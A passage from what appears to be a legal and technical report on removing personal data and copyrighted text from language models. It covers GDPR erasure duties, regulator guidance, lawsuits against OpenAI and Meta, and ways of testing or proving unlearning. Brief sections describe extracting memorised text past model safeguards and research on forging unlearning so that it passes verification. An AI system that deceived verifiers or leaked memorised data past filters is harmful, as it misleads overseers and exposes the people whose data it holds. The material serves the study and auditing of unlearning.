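*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how erasure and rectification work in machine learning, warns that Article 11 could become a dangerous loophole. CNIL thinks that developers generally can't find everything a model has memorized about a person without her help, and a developer could turn this into a standard refusal. Grasshoff and colleagues also read Article 11 as prohibiting a developer from processing extra information solely to identify someone, and they point out that attacking a model to find one person's data may expose other people's. But Article 11 only exempts the developer from having to process such information. A test that uses the address she has supplied also carries little risk for anyone else. Once she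 has sent the page and a prompt that works, the developer has little basis for claiming that it can't identify her.

### One month, or three

Under Article 12, the developer must tell her without undue delay, and within one month at most, what it has done. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has many requests to handle, but it must tell her about the extension and the reason for it within the first month. If it refuses the request, it must tell her why within a month, and that she can complain to an authority or go to court.

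A developer can feasibly delete a page from a dataset within this time, but not retrain a large model for each request. CNIL therefore allows developers to collect requests and handle them together in a periodic retrain. If a developer releases a retrained model every six months and requests arrive evenly, half of the people who make them will wait longer than three months, even if training takes no time. For them, CNIL suggests using filters until the next retrain.

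It also accepts that retraining may be disproportionate altogether. The answer depends on how sensitive the data is and what harm its disclosure could do, compared with the cost and difficulty for the developer. Two of CNIL's examples show how this works:

- A public figure asks for removal from a large language model that correctly informs users about the functions of public figures. Because retraining is very expensive, the developer may in principle refuse.
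- A model built for insurance companies reveals how much someone received in settlement of a claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

The private address is closer to the insurance settlement. It is of little use to the public, and disclosure could put her in danger.

Legal scholars disagree about whether cost is a valid excuse. Juliussen and colleagues, in a 2023 article quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, argue that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method had a proven guarantee. The text of the GDPR gives this view some support, since Article 17 mentions the cost of implementation only for the duty to inform others about an erasure request, not for the erasure itself. CNIL considers cost mainly under the right to object, which involves weighing interests. That reasoning is weaker if the developer processed the data unlawfully, because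 that ground for erasure requires no weighing. CNIL can still appeal to the general principle that data protection must be balanced against other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, but its guidance doesn't bind the courts.

### Filters that nobody can get around

CNIL regards retraining as the most effective technique. It accepts filters instead if the developer demonstrates that they are effective and robust, by which it means that nobody can circumvent them. Taken literally, this condition is extremely strict, and the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it in the book extraction experiment. A developer that has published its weights can't meet it on its own. CNIL expects such a developer to make sure that those who use the model install the filters.

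CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have asked for erasure. A general rule might detect any private person's name next to a street address and mask the address. The developer then doesn't need to store a list of sensitive addresses, and the rule also protects people who never made a request. If a chatbot uses a list, it might guess an address for most names but refuse for one woman's, and a stranger can infer that she objected and that there may be something to find. CNIL wants developers who use a list to assess this risk.

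CNIL identifies two main techniques, neither of which is unlearning, but it leaves room for other effective methods. It warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse. Even with better unlearning, a model might lose quality as requests accumulate, as in the MUSE tests, and Grasshoff and colleagues consider it unclear how much loss would excuse a developer from complying. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, so a developer of such a system could violate the Act by carelessly carrying out an erasure request.

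### Copies in other hands

If the developer has passed her data on to particular recipients, Article 19 requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires reasonable steps to inform other controllers who are processing it. These duties matter because companies fine-tune, combine and redistribute models. Grasshoff and colleagues use "models in the dark" for derived models that neither the person nor the original developer can trace.

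How much the developer can do depends on how it distributes the model. If it runs the model only on its own servers, it can replace the old version. If it has licensed the model to known customers, CNIL expects it to send them an updated version, if necessary with a contract that forbids them to use any other. A developer that has published the weights may not know who holds them, and Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone. Meta's Llama models, for example, have had more than a billion downloads.

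Comparing the old and new versions of a model can reveal the deleted data as well as whose it was. Grasshoff and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bertran and colleagues in which attackers compared versions of simple models and reconstructed the deleted record with high accuracy. Exact unlearning also carries this risk, because the attack exploits the difference between the versions rather than a flaw in the removal. The developer cannot recall copies of the old version that people have already downloaded.

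### What the EDPB's draft asks for

The EDPB adopted Guidelines 03/2026 on July 7, 2026, as a draft for consultation, and may still change the text. Comments closed on October 30 (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). EPIC, an American privacy organization, has urged the EDPB to go further.

The EDPB states in paragraph 60 that, with current technology, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. The passage is about harm to the people whose data developers scrape, and it lists the difficulty of deletion among the consequences that a developer must consider when it weighs its interests against theirs. The statement therefore gives developers little excuse, because the argument against collecting someone's address is stronger when the address will be hard to remove later.

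The draft's only direct discussion of unlearning is in paragraph 74. It concerns what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, yet a company that scrapes the web will almost inevitably collect some. The EDPB proposes a way to limit the prohibition for a developer that meets four conditions. Its processing must resemble that of a search engine in relevant ways, it must collect the sensitive data only incidentally, it must be unable to tell reliably in advance what it will collect, and it must take measures against disclosure. These measures include at least the following:

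1. **Before collection,** the developer defines precise criteria and filters out sensitive sources.
2. **After collection,** it deletes special-category data from the dataset as soon as it finds any. If someone asks for deletion, a plausible indication that the data belongs to a special category is enough.
3. **During development,** it makes the model resistant to extraction, tests it, and adds output filters.
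4. **After development,** it monitors outputs constantly. If sensitive data still appears, it immediately strengthens the filters or restricts certain prompts.

Under the draft, developers should also consider unlearning or other processes with equal effect for the longer term. The sentence ends "is necessary," apparently a slip for "if necessary" or "as necessary," so the firmness of this duty will need to be clarified in the final version. The EDPB says that if unlearning algorithms become able to "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model," they may provide an alternative to output filters or retraining.

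No approximate method in common use for language models offers such a guarantee. NPO, for example, comes with no proof about what remains in the weights, and benchmark tests can't supply one, because a model that passes them may still leak the data occasionally. Some approximate methods come with a proof that the result is within a stated ε and δ of retraining. But the proofs usually depend on mathematical assumptions that large neural networks don't satisfy, and they guarantee closeness to a retrained model rather than deletion. To accept such a proof, an authority would have to decide that a small enough ε amounts to a guarantee.

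Exact unlearning comes much closer, but even it would guarantee that a fact is deleted only if the forget set included every page containing that fact.

Paragraph 74 doesn't directly cover the woman's request, because a home address does not normally belong to a special category. It also describes what a developer must do to limit the prohibition in Article 9, not how to answer requests under Article 17. She could still cite it as the EDPB's view of what counts as real deletion. The developer could reply that it should not have to do more for an address than for a medical record, and that the EDPB currently accepts filters for medical records.

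The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also add a similar compromise to the GDPR. A developer that found special-category data in a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to protect the data effectively from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reports that campaigners think the planned changes put AI companies' interests above citizens' rights.

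### The analogy with search engines

The EDPB borrowed its conditions from case law on search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The EU's Court of Justice held that Google was a controller in its own right, and that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name (known as delisting) even if the newspaper published the page lawfully and keeps it online.

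In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court held that the prohibition on processing special-category data without an exception applies to search engines, but only "within the framework of [their] responsibilities, powers and capabilities." A search engine couldn't operate if it had to check billions of pages in advance, so in practice the duty arises when someone asks for delisting. The search engine must then weigh that person's rights against the public's freedom of information.

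An AI developer that scrapes the web can't check every page in advance either. But Privacy World objects that the Court could be lenient with search engines because they can always undo the harm for a particular person. Once Google has delisted a page, anyone can search for the name and see that the link is gone. A developer that adds a filter leaves the weights unchanged, and the person has no comparable way to check. On this view, the EDPB has extended the same leniency to AI developers, even though they lack the ability that justified it for search engines.

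Delisting is itself a form of output suppression, which weakens the part of this objection about the weights. The page stays online, and Google can keep it in its index and show it in response to searches that don't include the person's name. The Court accepted this because a search for a name can give anyone a detailed profile of that person, and delisting prevents that harm. A filter that reliably kept a chatbot from giving out the woman's address would protect her in much the same way.

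A more serious difference is that removal is harder to verify in a chatbot than in a search engine. A person can check a delisting by searching for her name and looking for one link. A chatbot can receive endless different prompts and may answer the same one differently each time, so she can learn little about its future answers from one that leaves out her data. A search engine also keeps control of its index, while a developer that has published its model's weights cannot control what others do with them. The analogy with delisting therefore suits a model that runs only on the developer's servers much better than one that anybody can download.

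### A record of diligence

Privacy World argues that the EDPB is in effect asking for "a defensible record of diligence," although the EDPB writes as if developers had to reduce the harm itself. Developers can document their criteria, the sources they excluded, the filters they applied and the requests they honored, but they can't know in advance everything they collect or remove afterwards what the model has learned. Privacy World doesn't object to this kind of standard but wants the EDPB to state it openly, because it affects what an authority can punish and what a claimant must prove.

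If diligence is enough, a developer that followed a good procedure has complied even if the chatbot later reveals the address, whereas one leak may prove a violation if the result counts. The draft lists measures and sets no maximum rate of leaks, which supports the diligence reading. But paragraph 75 requires the developer to demonstrate that its measures are "relevant and effective," and the next paragraph requires it to check them regularly and replace those that don't work. Written policies would not satisfy this if the developer's own tests showed that the filter failed. The standard is probably best described as diligence that includes measuring results.

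Such a record of the woman's request would include the date she wrote, the pages the developer found and deleted, the prompts it tried before and after installing the filter, and the date of the next retrain. The developer may need to keep her address to run these tests. CNIL allows the developer to use the information she supplied only to handle her request, so it can't go into the next training set.

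### Irish supervision and noyb's complaints

Many large AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead regulator under the GDPR. The DPC (2026) reported in September that it had engaged with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC highlights improvements in the legal basis for processing, transparency, data minimization and the protection of children. The full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has a chapter on the right to object but none on erasure. It describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that is meant to influence products before they launch.

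The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026) shows the same preference for prevention. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could access, but promised not to after the regulator objected. This is better than any later unlearning for people whose messages would have ended up in a model, but it doesn't help the woman whose address is already in one.

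European authorities also jointly examined erasure in 2025, because people often exercise this right and often complain about it. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) presents the results. According to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*, 32 authorities and 764 controllers took part. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 gathered facts. The exercise covered organizations of all kinds, not AI developers in particular.

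Complaints by noyb have not yet produced a decision on what a developer must do to a model. noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in Austria in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him, and according to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not prevent this. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not for it alone, and that the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit of the Irish authority in January 2025. About 20 months later, noyb's case overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the complaint as pending.

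The other complaint, which noyb (2025) filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT falsely said that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and mixed true details about his life into the story. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such results. OpenAI has since updated its model to correct the claim, but noyb argues that the false information may still exist inside the system, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. The Irish authority has taken over this case as well, and noyb lists it as pending.

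Both complaints rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle, and they show a limit of unlearning. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the model makes up a hallucination rather than reproducing an error in its training data. If no page ever called Holmen a murderer, there is no page to put in the forget set, and a retrained reference model might invent the same story. OpenAI could remove every page about him, but a model with no training data about a person may still make something up when a user asks. A filter or a correction addresses this harm more directly than unlearning does. It is also unsettled whether every invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. For Jansen, this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, and by that test the accusation against Holmen would count.

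### California's deletion right

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete their personal information. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend that once by another 45. An amendment in effect since January 2025, AB 1008, clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats," including AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information." The Hamburg authority's argument that a language model stores no personal data would therefore be hard to make in California, at least for a model that can output such data.

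But the deletion right covers only information a business collected *from* the consumer. If the woman lived in California and the developer had scraped her address from someone else's website, she would probably have no right to deletion. The law also excludes much information lawfully available to the public. She would have a better case if she had typed the address into the chatbot herself and the developer had trained a model on her conversations. Exceptions for security, free speech and certain internal uses could still defeat her request. She couldn't sue over a refusal, because only the state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce this part of the law.

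AB 1008 does not specify how to delete information from a model. Its wording refers to what an AI *system* can output, so a developer might argue that a system with a reliable filter no longer contains the requester's address under AB 1008. The EDPB's test for anonymity leaves less room for this argument, since it also considers extraction directly from the model. California's regulations let a business comply either by permanently and completely erasing the information from its existing systems, except backups, or by deidentifying it so that nobody could reasonably use it to infer something about a particular consumer or link it to that consumer. A developer could try to show that approximate unlearning deidentifies the information, without claiming that it has erased every trace from the weights. The developer would also have to commit publicly to not reidentifying the data and contractually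 bind anyone who receives the model to the same rules, which is difficult if it has published the weights.

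## How would technical evidence of removal be tested in a dispute?

If a developer claims to have removed the novel or deidentified the woman's address, the other side will want to check. In an American lawsuit, both sides normally hire experts, and the judge decides whether a jury may hear their testimony.

### Getting past the judge

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that

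1. the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury,
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
4. the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this approach to engineers and other technical experts and stressed that the list is flexible, so a method can do badly on one factor and still be admitted.

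Suppose the developer's expert wants to testify that the novel has been removed because the model scores well on an unlearning metric. The expert would need to replace a vague claim such as "the model has forgotten the novel" with one that can be tested, such as "the model correctly continues fewer than one in 1,000 passages of the novel." Researchers can also check the metric on small models whose training data they know, as Dorna and colleagues did. TOFU and MUSE both appeared at peer-reviewed conferences, which helps the expert too. But the reviewers judged them as tools for comparing algorithms, and an expert who changes a metric's formula loses some of that support.

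The error rate is a bigger problem. A metric can pass a model that still holds the text, or fail a model that never had it. The truth ratio had an AUC of 0.95 in the experiment by Dorna and colleagues, but AUC measures how well a metric ranks models, not how often it errs. The error rate depends on where the expert sets the passing threshold. Even a metric that made no mistakes on the 30 models that had learned the facts could have a true error rate of almost 10%, because 30 is a small sample. A passing p-value may also only mean that the expert asked too few questions to detect a difference.

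No standards body has settled how many prompts to use, which sampling settings to choose, or whether to quantize the model first. The expert can partly make up for this by writing down the whole procedure and giving it to the other side before running the test. Researchers use these benchmarks widely but also criticize them in print. The convention that 50 matching tokens indicate memorization has a better claim to general acceptance, but it doesn't help show that text is absent.

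A judge must also ask whether the evidence fits the dispute. A membership inference test may be reliable and still not help a jury decide whether two chapters are substantially similar. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that judges may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who validated a metric on 1-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on the text would have to explain why it also works on a far larger commercial model that learned the text in its original training.

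If the model has printed a page of the novelist's book, her expert has an easier task than the developer's expert. Anyone can compare the two texts, so her expert mainly has to rule out coincidence and show that the prompt didn't supply the words. The developer's claim that nothing from the book remains in the model depends entirely on the method used to test for it.

Other countries handle expert evidence differently. German civil courts usually appoint their own expert when they need one, and in England an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client.

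### A stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, such as one who uses a language model to grade similarity, as Scharrenberg and Sun did. It is less clear what happens if a party submits the grades without an expert. A committee of the federal judiciary drafted Rule 707 to cover that case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the example of a program that compares two works of art for similarity (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

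UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the original draft, which would have applied the conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. After mixed public comments, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under an accompanying note, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar conditions, whether its output is reproducible, and whether independent evaluators and the other side had access to it.

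Proposed Rule 707 is not law and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to put the revised draft forward, and its parent committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again in Boston on October 15 (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

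Draft Rule 707 concerns machine output that resembles an expert's opinion. It would probably make little difference to unlearning disputes, since few parties would submit benchmark scores without an expert to explain them. The draft also does not seem to cover a chapter that the disputed model wrote, because the chapter is the alleged copy rather than something like an expert's opinion.

### When the test is inconclusive

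If experts test the unlearned model thoroughly and don't find the text, but can't rule out that it is still there, which side wins depends on the type of case.

In an infringement suit, the novelist has to prove that the version of the model she is suing over copies her book. Passages she extracted from the old version support a claim for past copying, but the developer will say they prove nothing about the new one. She has the burden of proof, so an inconclusive test of the new version favors the developer. If the developer relies on fair use, however, it bears the burden on that defense as a whole. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adds that an author need not prove market harm, though she may have to identify the relevant markets.

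An inconclusive test also helps a developer accused of contempt, because the novelist needs clear and convincing evidence that the developer broke the order. But once she proves a violation, the developer must show that it took all reasonable steps to comply.

In a GDPR inquiry the developer has to demonstrate compliance, so the same test may count against it. The data protection authority can demand information and access to the developer's equipment, and it can start from the EDPB's list of attacks. In a 2023 case about a hack of the Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that when individuals sue for damages, the controller must likewise prove that its security measures were appropriate. A fine also requires that the controller acted intentionally or negligently.

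### Looking hard enough

Failing to find a text is good evidence of absence only if the test would probably have found it. Let *d* be the probability that a test finds the text if it is there, and suppose the test never reports text that isn't there. If the test finds nothing, then

odds that the text is there = previous odds × (1 − *d*).

Suppose that before the test there is a 50% chance that the text is still in the model, and let *d* be the probability that the test finds the text if it is there. If *d* is 0.95, a negative result lowers the chance that the text is there to about 5%. If *d* is 0.2, a negative result lowers it only to 44%. The number of prompts alone doesn't determine *d*, because a million badly chosen prompts may be less likely to find the text than ten good ones.

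Researchers can estimate *d* by taking models they know still hold the text, suppressing it in several ways, and measuring how often the test finds it. This is better than running the test on the model before unlearning, because unlearning may have hidden the text from that particular test without removing it. If so, *d* is much lower for the new version, even if the test extracted 95 of 100 passages from the old version and none from the new one. An expert who has tested models with suppressed text can give the judge an error rate that is relevant to the dispute.

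### Fifty tokens in Kadrey

In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs and Meta both had experts test how much of the plaintiffs' books the Llama models would reproduce. Meta had given its models further training, which it called "mitigations", to stop them from outputting memorized text. Its expert used prompts meant to draw out training data and could not get more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books from any model. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests with the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, but she also testified that the model could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

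Her results may well have shown memorization under the 50-token convention, but Judge Chhabria considered the amount of text too small to matter. The two views are compatible because he was deciding whether Meta's use was fair, and 50-token excerpts are no substitute for reading a novel. He could rule without a trial because the experts largely agreed. If experts disagree about a fact that might affect whether a use is fair, a jury has to settle it.

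Chhabria wrote that the mitigations seemed to have worked, so an American judge has given weight to output suppression in a fair use case. But these tests don't show what the models would output if someone fine-tuned the mitigations away, which anyone with the downloaded weights can try. The ruling also binds only the thirteen authors who sued, and Chhabria faulted them for not presenting evidence that Meta's models would flood the market with competing books.

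In June 2026 the authors suing Meta asked Judge Chhabria for permission to appeal (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). The part of the case still before him concerns whether Meta shared pirated books with other users while downloading them (Van der Sar, *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*). On October 28 he took over three more suits by authors against Meta (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta*, 2026). The plaintiffs in those suits can commission their own tests.

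On October 19, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it later deleted (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026). If a developer in an unlearning dispute has similarly destroyed every copy of the forget set, nobody can use it to test whether the model still reproduces that data. The novelist can supply another copy of her book, but the web page with the woman's address may no longer exist. A neutral third party could keep a locked copy of the forget set until the dispute is over.

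### Whose prompts are fair?

The *New York Times* filed 100 examples of regurgitation with its complaint, each produced by prompting GPT-4 with the opening of an article. In February 2024 OpenAI accused the *Times* of having paid someone to "hack" its products and said that the examples had taken "tens of thousands of attempts." The *Times* replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

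Whether such prompts are fair depends on what they are supposed to prove. Even a very unusual prompt can show that a model has memorized an article, as long as the prompt doesn't contain the text that comes out. A long verbatim match is still evidence of memorization if many other attempts fail, but those failures matter when estimating how often users see such text. If 100 examples took 20,000 attempts, the success rate was 0.5%, and it could be far lower for people who aren't trying to extract articles. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in a brief supporting OpenAI that courts should judge how transformative a model is by its outputs "under realistic conditions" (Sag, 2026, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). That makes sense for fair use, but it would be the wrong test for an order that forbids storing a work in the weights.

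The other side may never learn about failed extraction attempts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a related case brought by book authors, a judge ruled in August 2024 that the authors' lawyers did not have to hand over prompts and outputs they had left out of the complaint, because this material was part of their confidential preparation. Experts who testify, however, must disclose the data they considered, so a judge who wants to know how often extraction fails should look to an expert's complete test records rather than a lawyer's selected examples.

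### Access to OpenAI's data and logs

In 2024 OpenAI let the newspapers search its training data on two virtual machines that it controlled. Lawyers and experts for the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching by November, when OpenAI engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers had to redo part of the work. The newspapers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a system change that the newspapers had requested. An auditor would do better to keep the results on a machine that the developer can't alter.

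The parties then fought over records of what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, an obligation that ended in September. The newspapers had wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only those conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this, and OpenAI (2025) objected to her orders in December.

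On January 5, 2026, Judge Stein upheld the orders requiring OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, with identifying details removed, and not only the ones it had selected (National Law Review, 2026). He also rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation. She put off ruling on the plaintiffs' request to penalize OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The older logs are especially relevant to unlearning because they can show what the model produced without the filter.

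In a brief of October 23, 2026, OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). That is 1.2 per million, which supports the argument that ordinary users rarely see regurgitated articles. At that rate, a service that handles a billion chats a week would still produce about 1,200 such outputs weekly. If many of the chats took place after OpenAI installed the filter, the figure also partly measures how well the filter works.

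The figure is also little evidence about any particular article. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If users ask for a given article in one of every 100 million chats, a sample of 20 million chats has an 82% chance of containing no request for it. The article's absence from the logs is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model has memorized it. An expert has to ask the model for that article to find out.

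The publishers filed their own brief the same day, arguing that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer users is fair use (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). On November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The requests for a ruling without a trial are still pending, so no court has yet decided how much weight the 24 outputs or the *Times*'s examples deserve.

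### What an auditor can check

An auditor who can only send prompts is testing the whole system, including its filters. The auditor can find leaks and estimate how often a defined set of prompts causes them, but can't tell whether the developer has removed the text or suppressed it. The auditor also needs some assurance that the developer's customers use the same version. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and let the auditor check it against the running system.

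With access to the weights, the auditor can turn off the filters, calculate the probability the model assigns to each passage, and check whether quantization or a little further training brings the text back. The auditor is then much more likely to find any text that remains, but someone could later invent a better method that finds text these tests missed.

The most informative comparison would be with a model retrained without the novel, but the developer usually doesn't have one. A version trained before the novel came out can serve as a substitute, though it will also differ in other ways. The auditor could also write new passages in the novelist's style and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the new and real passages. If it assigns much higher probabilities to the real passages, it may have memorized them, or the imitations may be poor.

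*WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows why common metrics are hard to interpret without a reference. It examines a retrained model whose retain set contained texts with the same meaning as those in the forget set. The model's truth ratios for the two sets overlapped so much that no cutoff could reliably separate texts it had trained on from texts it hadn't. The novelist's situation is similar, because summaries and fan sites remain in the training data after her book is removed.

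### Watermarks planted in advance

One solution is to mark the data before training. Each data owner watermarks its texts with a faint statistical pattern in word choice that a program can detect. A model fine-tuned on these texts tends to reproduce the pattern in its answers, while a model that wasn't trained on them would not be expected to. The owner can therefore check for the watermark using prompts alone, without a reference model.

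Lu and colleagues want a metric to do two things. It should nearly always score higher for texts that influenced the model than for texts that didn't. And if a fraction of the forget set is still in the training data, the average score should be proportional to that fraction:

expected score ∝ number of forget-set texts still used ÷ size of the forget set.

One test uses a collection of 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 20 subject areas, with each area representing a data owner. If a model is retrained with 100 of one owner's 400 abstracts left in, the score for that owner should be a quarter of what it would be with all 400. A judge would find such a score much easier to interpret than a truth ratio.

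Watermarks can help only owners who plan ahead. A newspaper could mark next year's articles, but the novelist can't mark copies of her book that people have already scraped, and she may not want a program to change her wording. The woman's address is too short to carry a statistical pattern. The test also relies on the model's outputs, so a model that refuses to answer, or answers in different words, may show no watermark even though its weights still hold the content. A watermark that does appear may come from a review that quoted the marked edition.

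### How a developer could fool the check

These tests mostly assume that the developer is honest. Binchi Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024). A data owner in their study can plant special examples in the data and later test for their effects, or ask the developer for records that let someone reproduce the unlearning. They designed unlearning procedures that pass both checks while the model retains information from the data it was meant to forget.

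The forging research mentioned earlier raises a similar worry about training records. If different data can lead to the same weights, a dishonest developer might fabricate records of a training run that excluded the novel. But Suliman and colleagues found in *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* (2024) that the weights from known forgeries don't match closely enough to deceive someone who carefully repeats the training steps. They also argue that better forgeries would take an impractical amount of computation. Even so, records are more convincing if the developer deposited them with a third party before the dispute began.

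### Cryptographic proofs of unlearning

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer et al., 2022) describes a system in which, roughly, the developer first publishes fingerprints of its training set and model, which commit it to both without revealing them. After a deletion request, it publishes new fingerprints and a mathematical proof that the item is not in the new training set and that the new model results from the stated procedure. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the system on simple statistical models and small neural networks, which require far less computation than a large language model. Other researchers have proposed using secure hardware that certifies which program it ran. This is faster but requires trusting the manufacturer.

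Such a proof would do very well on the *Daubert* factors of testing and error rate, because the chance of a false proof passing is negligible if the cryptography is sound. But it covers only the items and procedure it names. It can show that one file of the novel is not in the new training set even if a second scan, with a few different characters, is still there. It doesn't prevent the developer from keeping the old model on another server. And if that procedure is NPO, the proof shows that the developer ran NPO correctly, not that NPO removed the book. A proof of full retraining would be far more valuable, especially under an order like Everalbum's, which depends on what data a company used to develop its model.

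## Which measurements could meet which legal tests?

Even a flawless proof that a developer ran a procedure leaves open what the procedure has to achieve. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions that could serve as the target, some for unlearning and others for copyright. The law still determines whether meeting one of them matters in court.

### Within a tolerance of retraining

The usual definition of approximate unlearning comes from differential privacy. It requires the probability of any outcome after unlearning to be at most e^ε times its probability after retraining, plus δ, and vice versa. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) calls a method that meets this definition an (ε, δ)-unlearner.

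An outcome can be anything the model does, such as printing a particular passage. Suppose a retrained model would print the passage once in a billion samples. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the unlearned model could print it up to about once in 100,000 samples, almost entirely because of δ. A court worried about rare leaks would therefore have to examine δ at least as closely as ε.

The best argument for this definition is that it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, while a benchmark score covers only the attacks someone tried. If people quantize both models, or fine-tune both on the same text, the resulting models still satisfy the same bound. A model that met the definition with small values could not relearn the novel much faster than the reference model learns it.

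The main objection is that the guarantee applies to a procedure, while a court must judge one particular model. With a δ of 0.00001, a method could fail completely once in 100,000 runs and still meet the definition, so meeting it doesn't establish whether the model in question came from a failed run. The two distributions also can't be measured directly for a large model. Marino and colleagues note that researchers instead use proxies such as ROUGE and membership inference, which brings back the problems of benchmarks. Nor does the guarantee cover someone who has kept the old model and compares it with the new one.

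### A guessing game

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, give the examiner that old model and reduce the tolerance almost to zero. Their standard, computational unlearning, borrows a game from cryptography:

1. The examiner chooses the training data, receives the trained model, and chooses a forget set.
2. The developer unlearns the forget set, and also retrains a control model from scratch without it.
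3. The examiner receives both models in random order and guesses which is which.

The method passes if no examiner with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. The examiner can see the weights in one version of the test and can only query the model in a weaker version.

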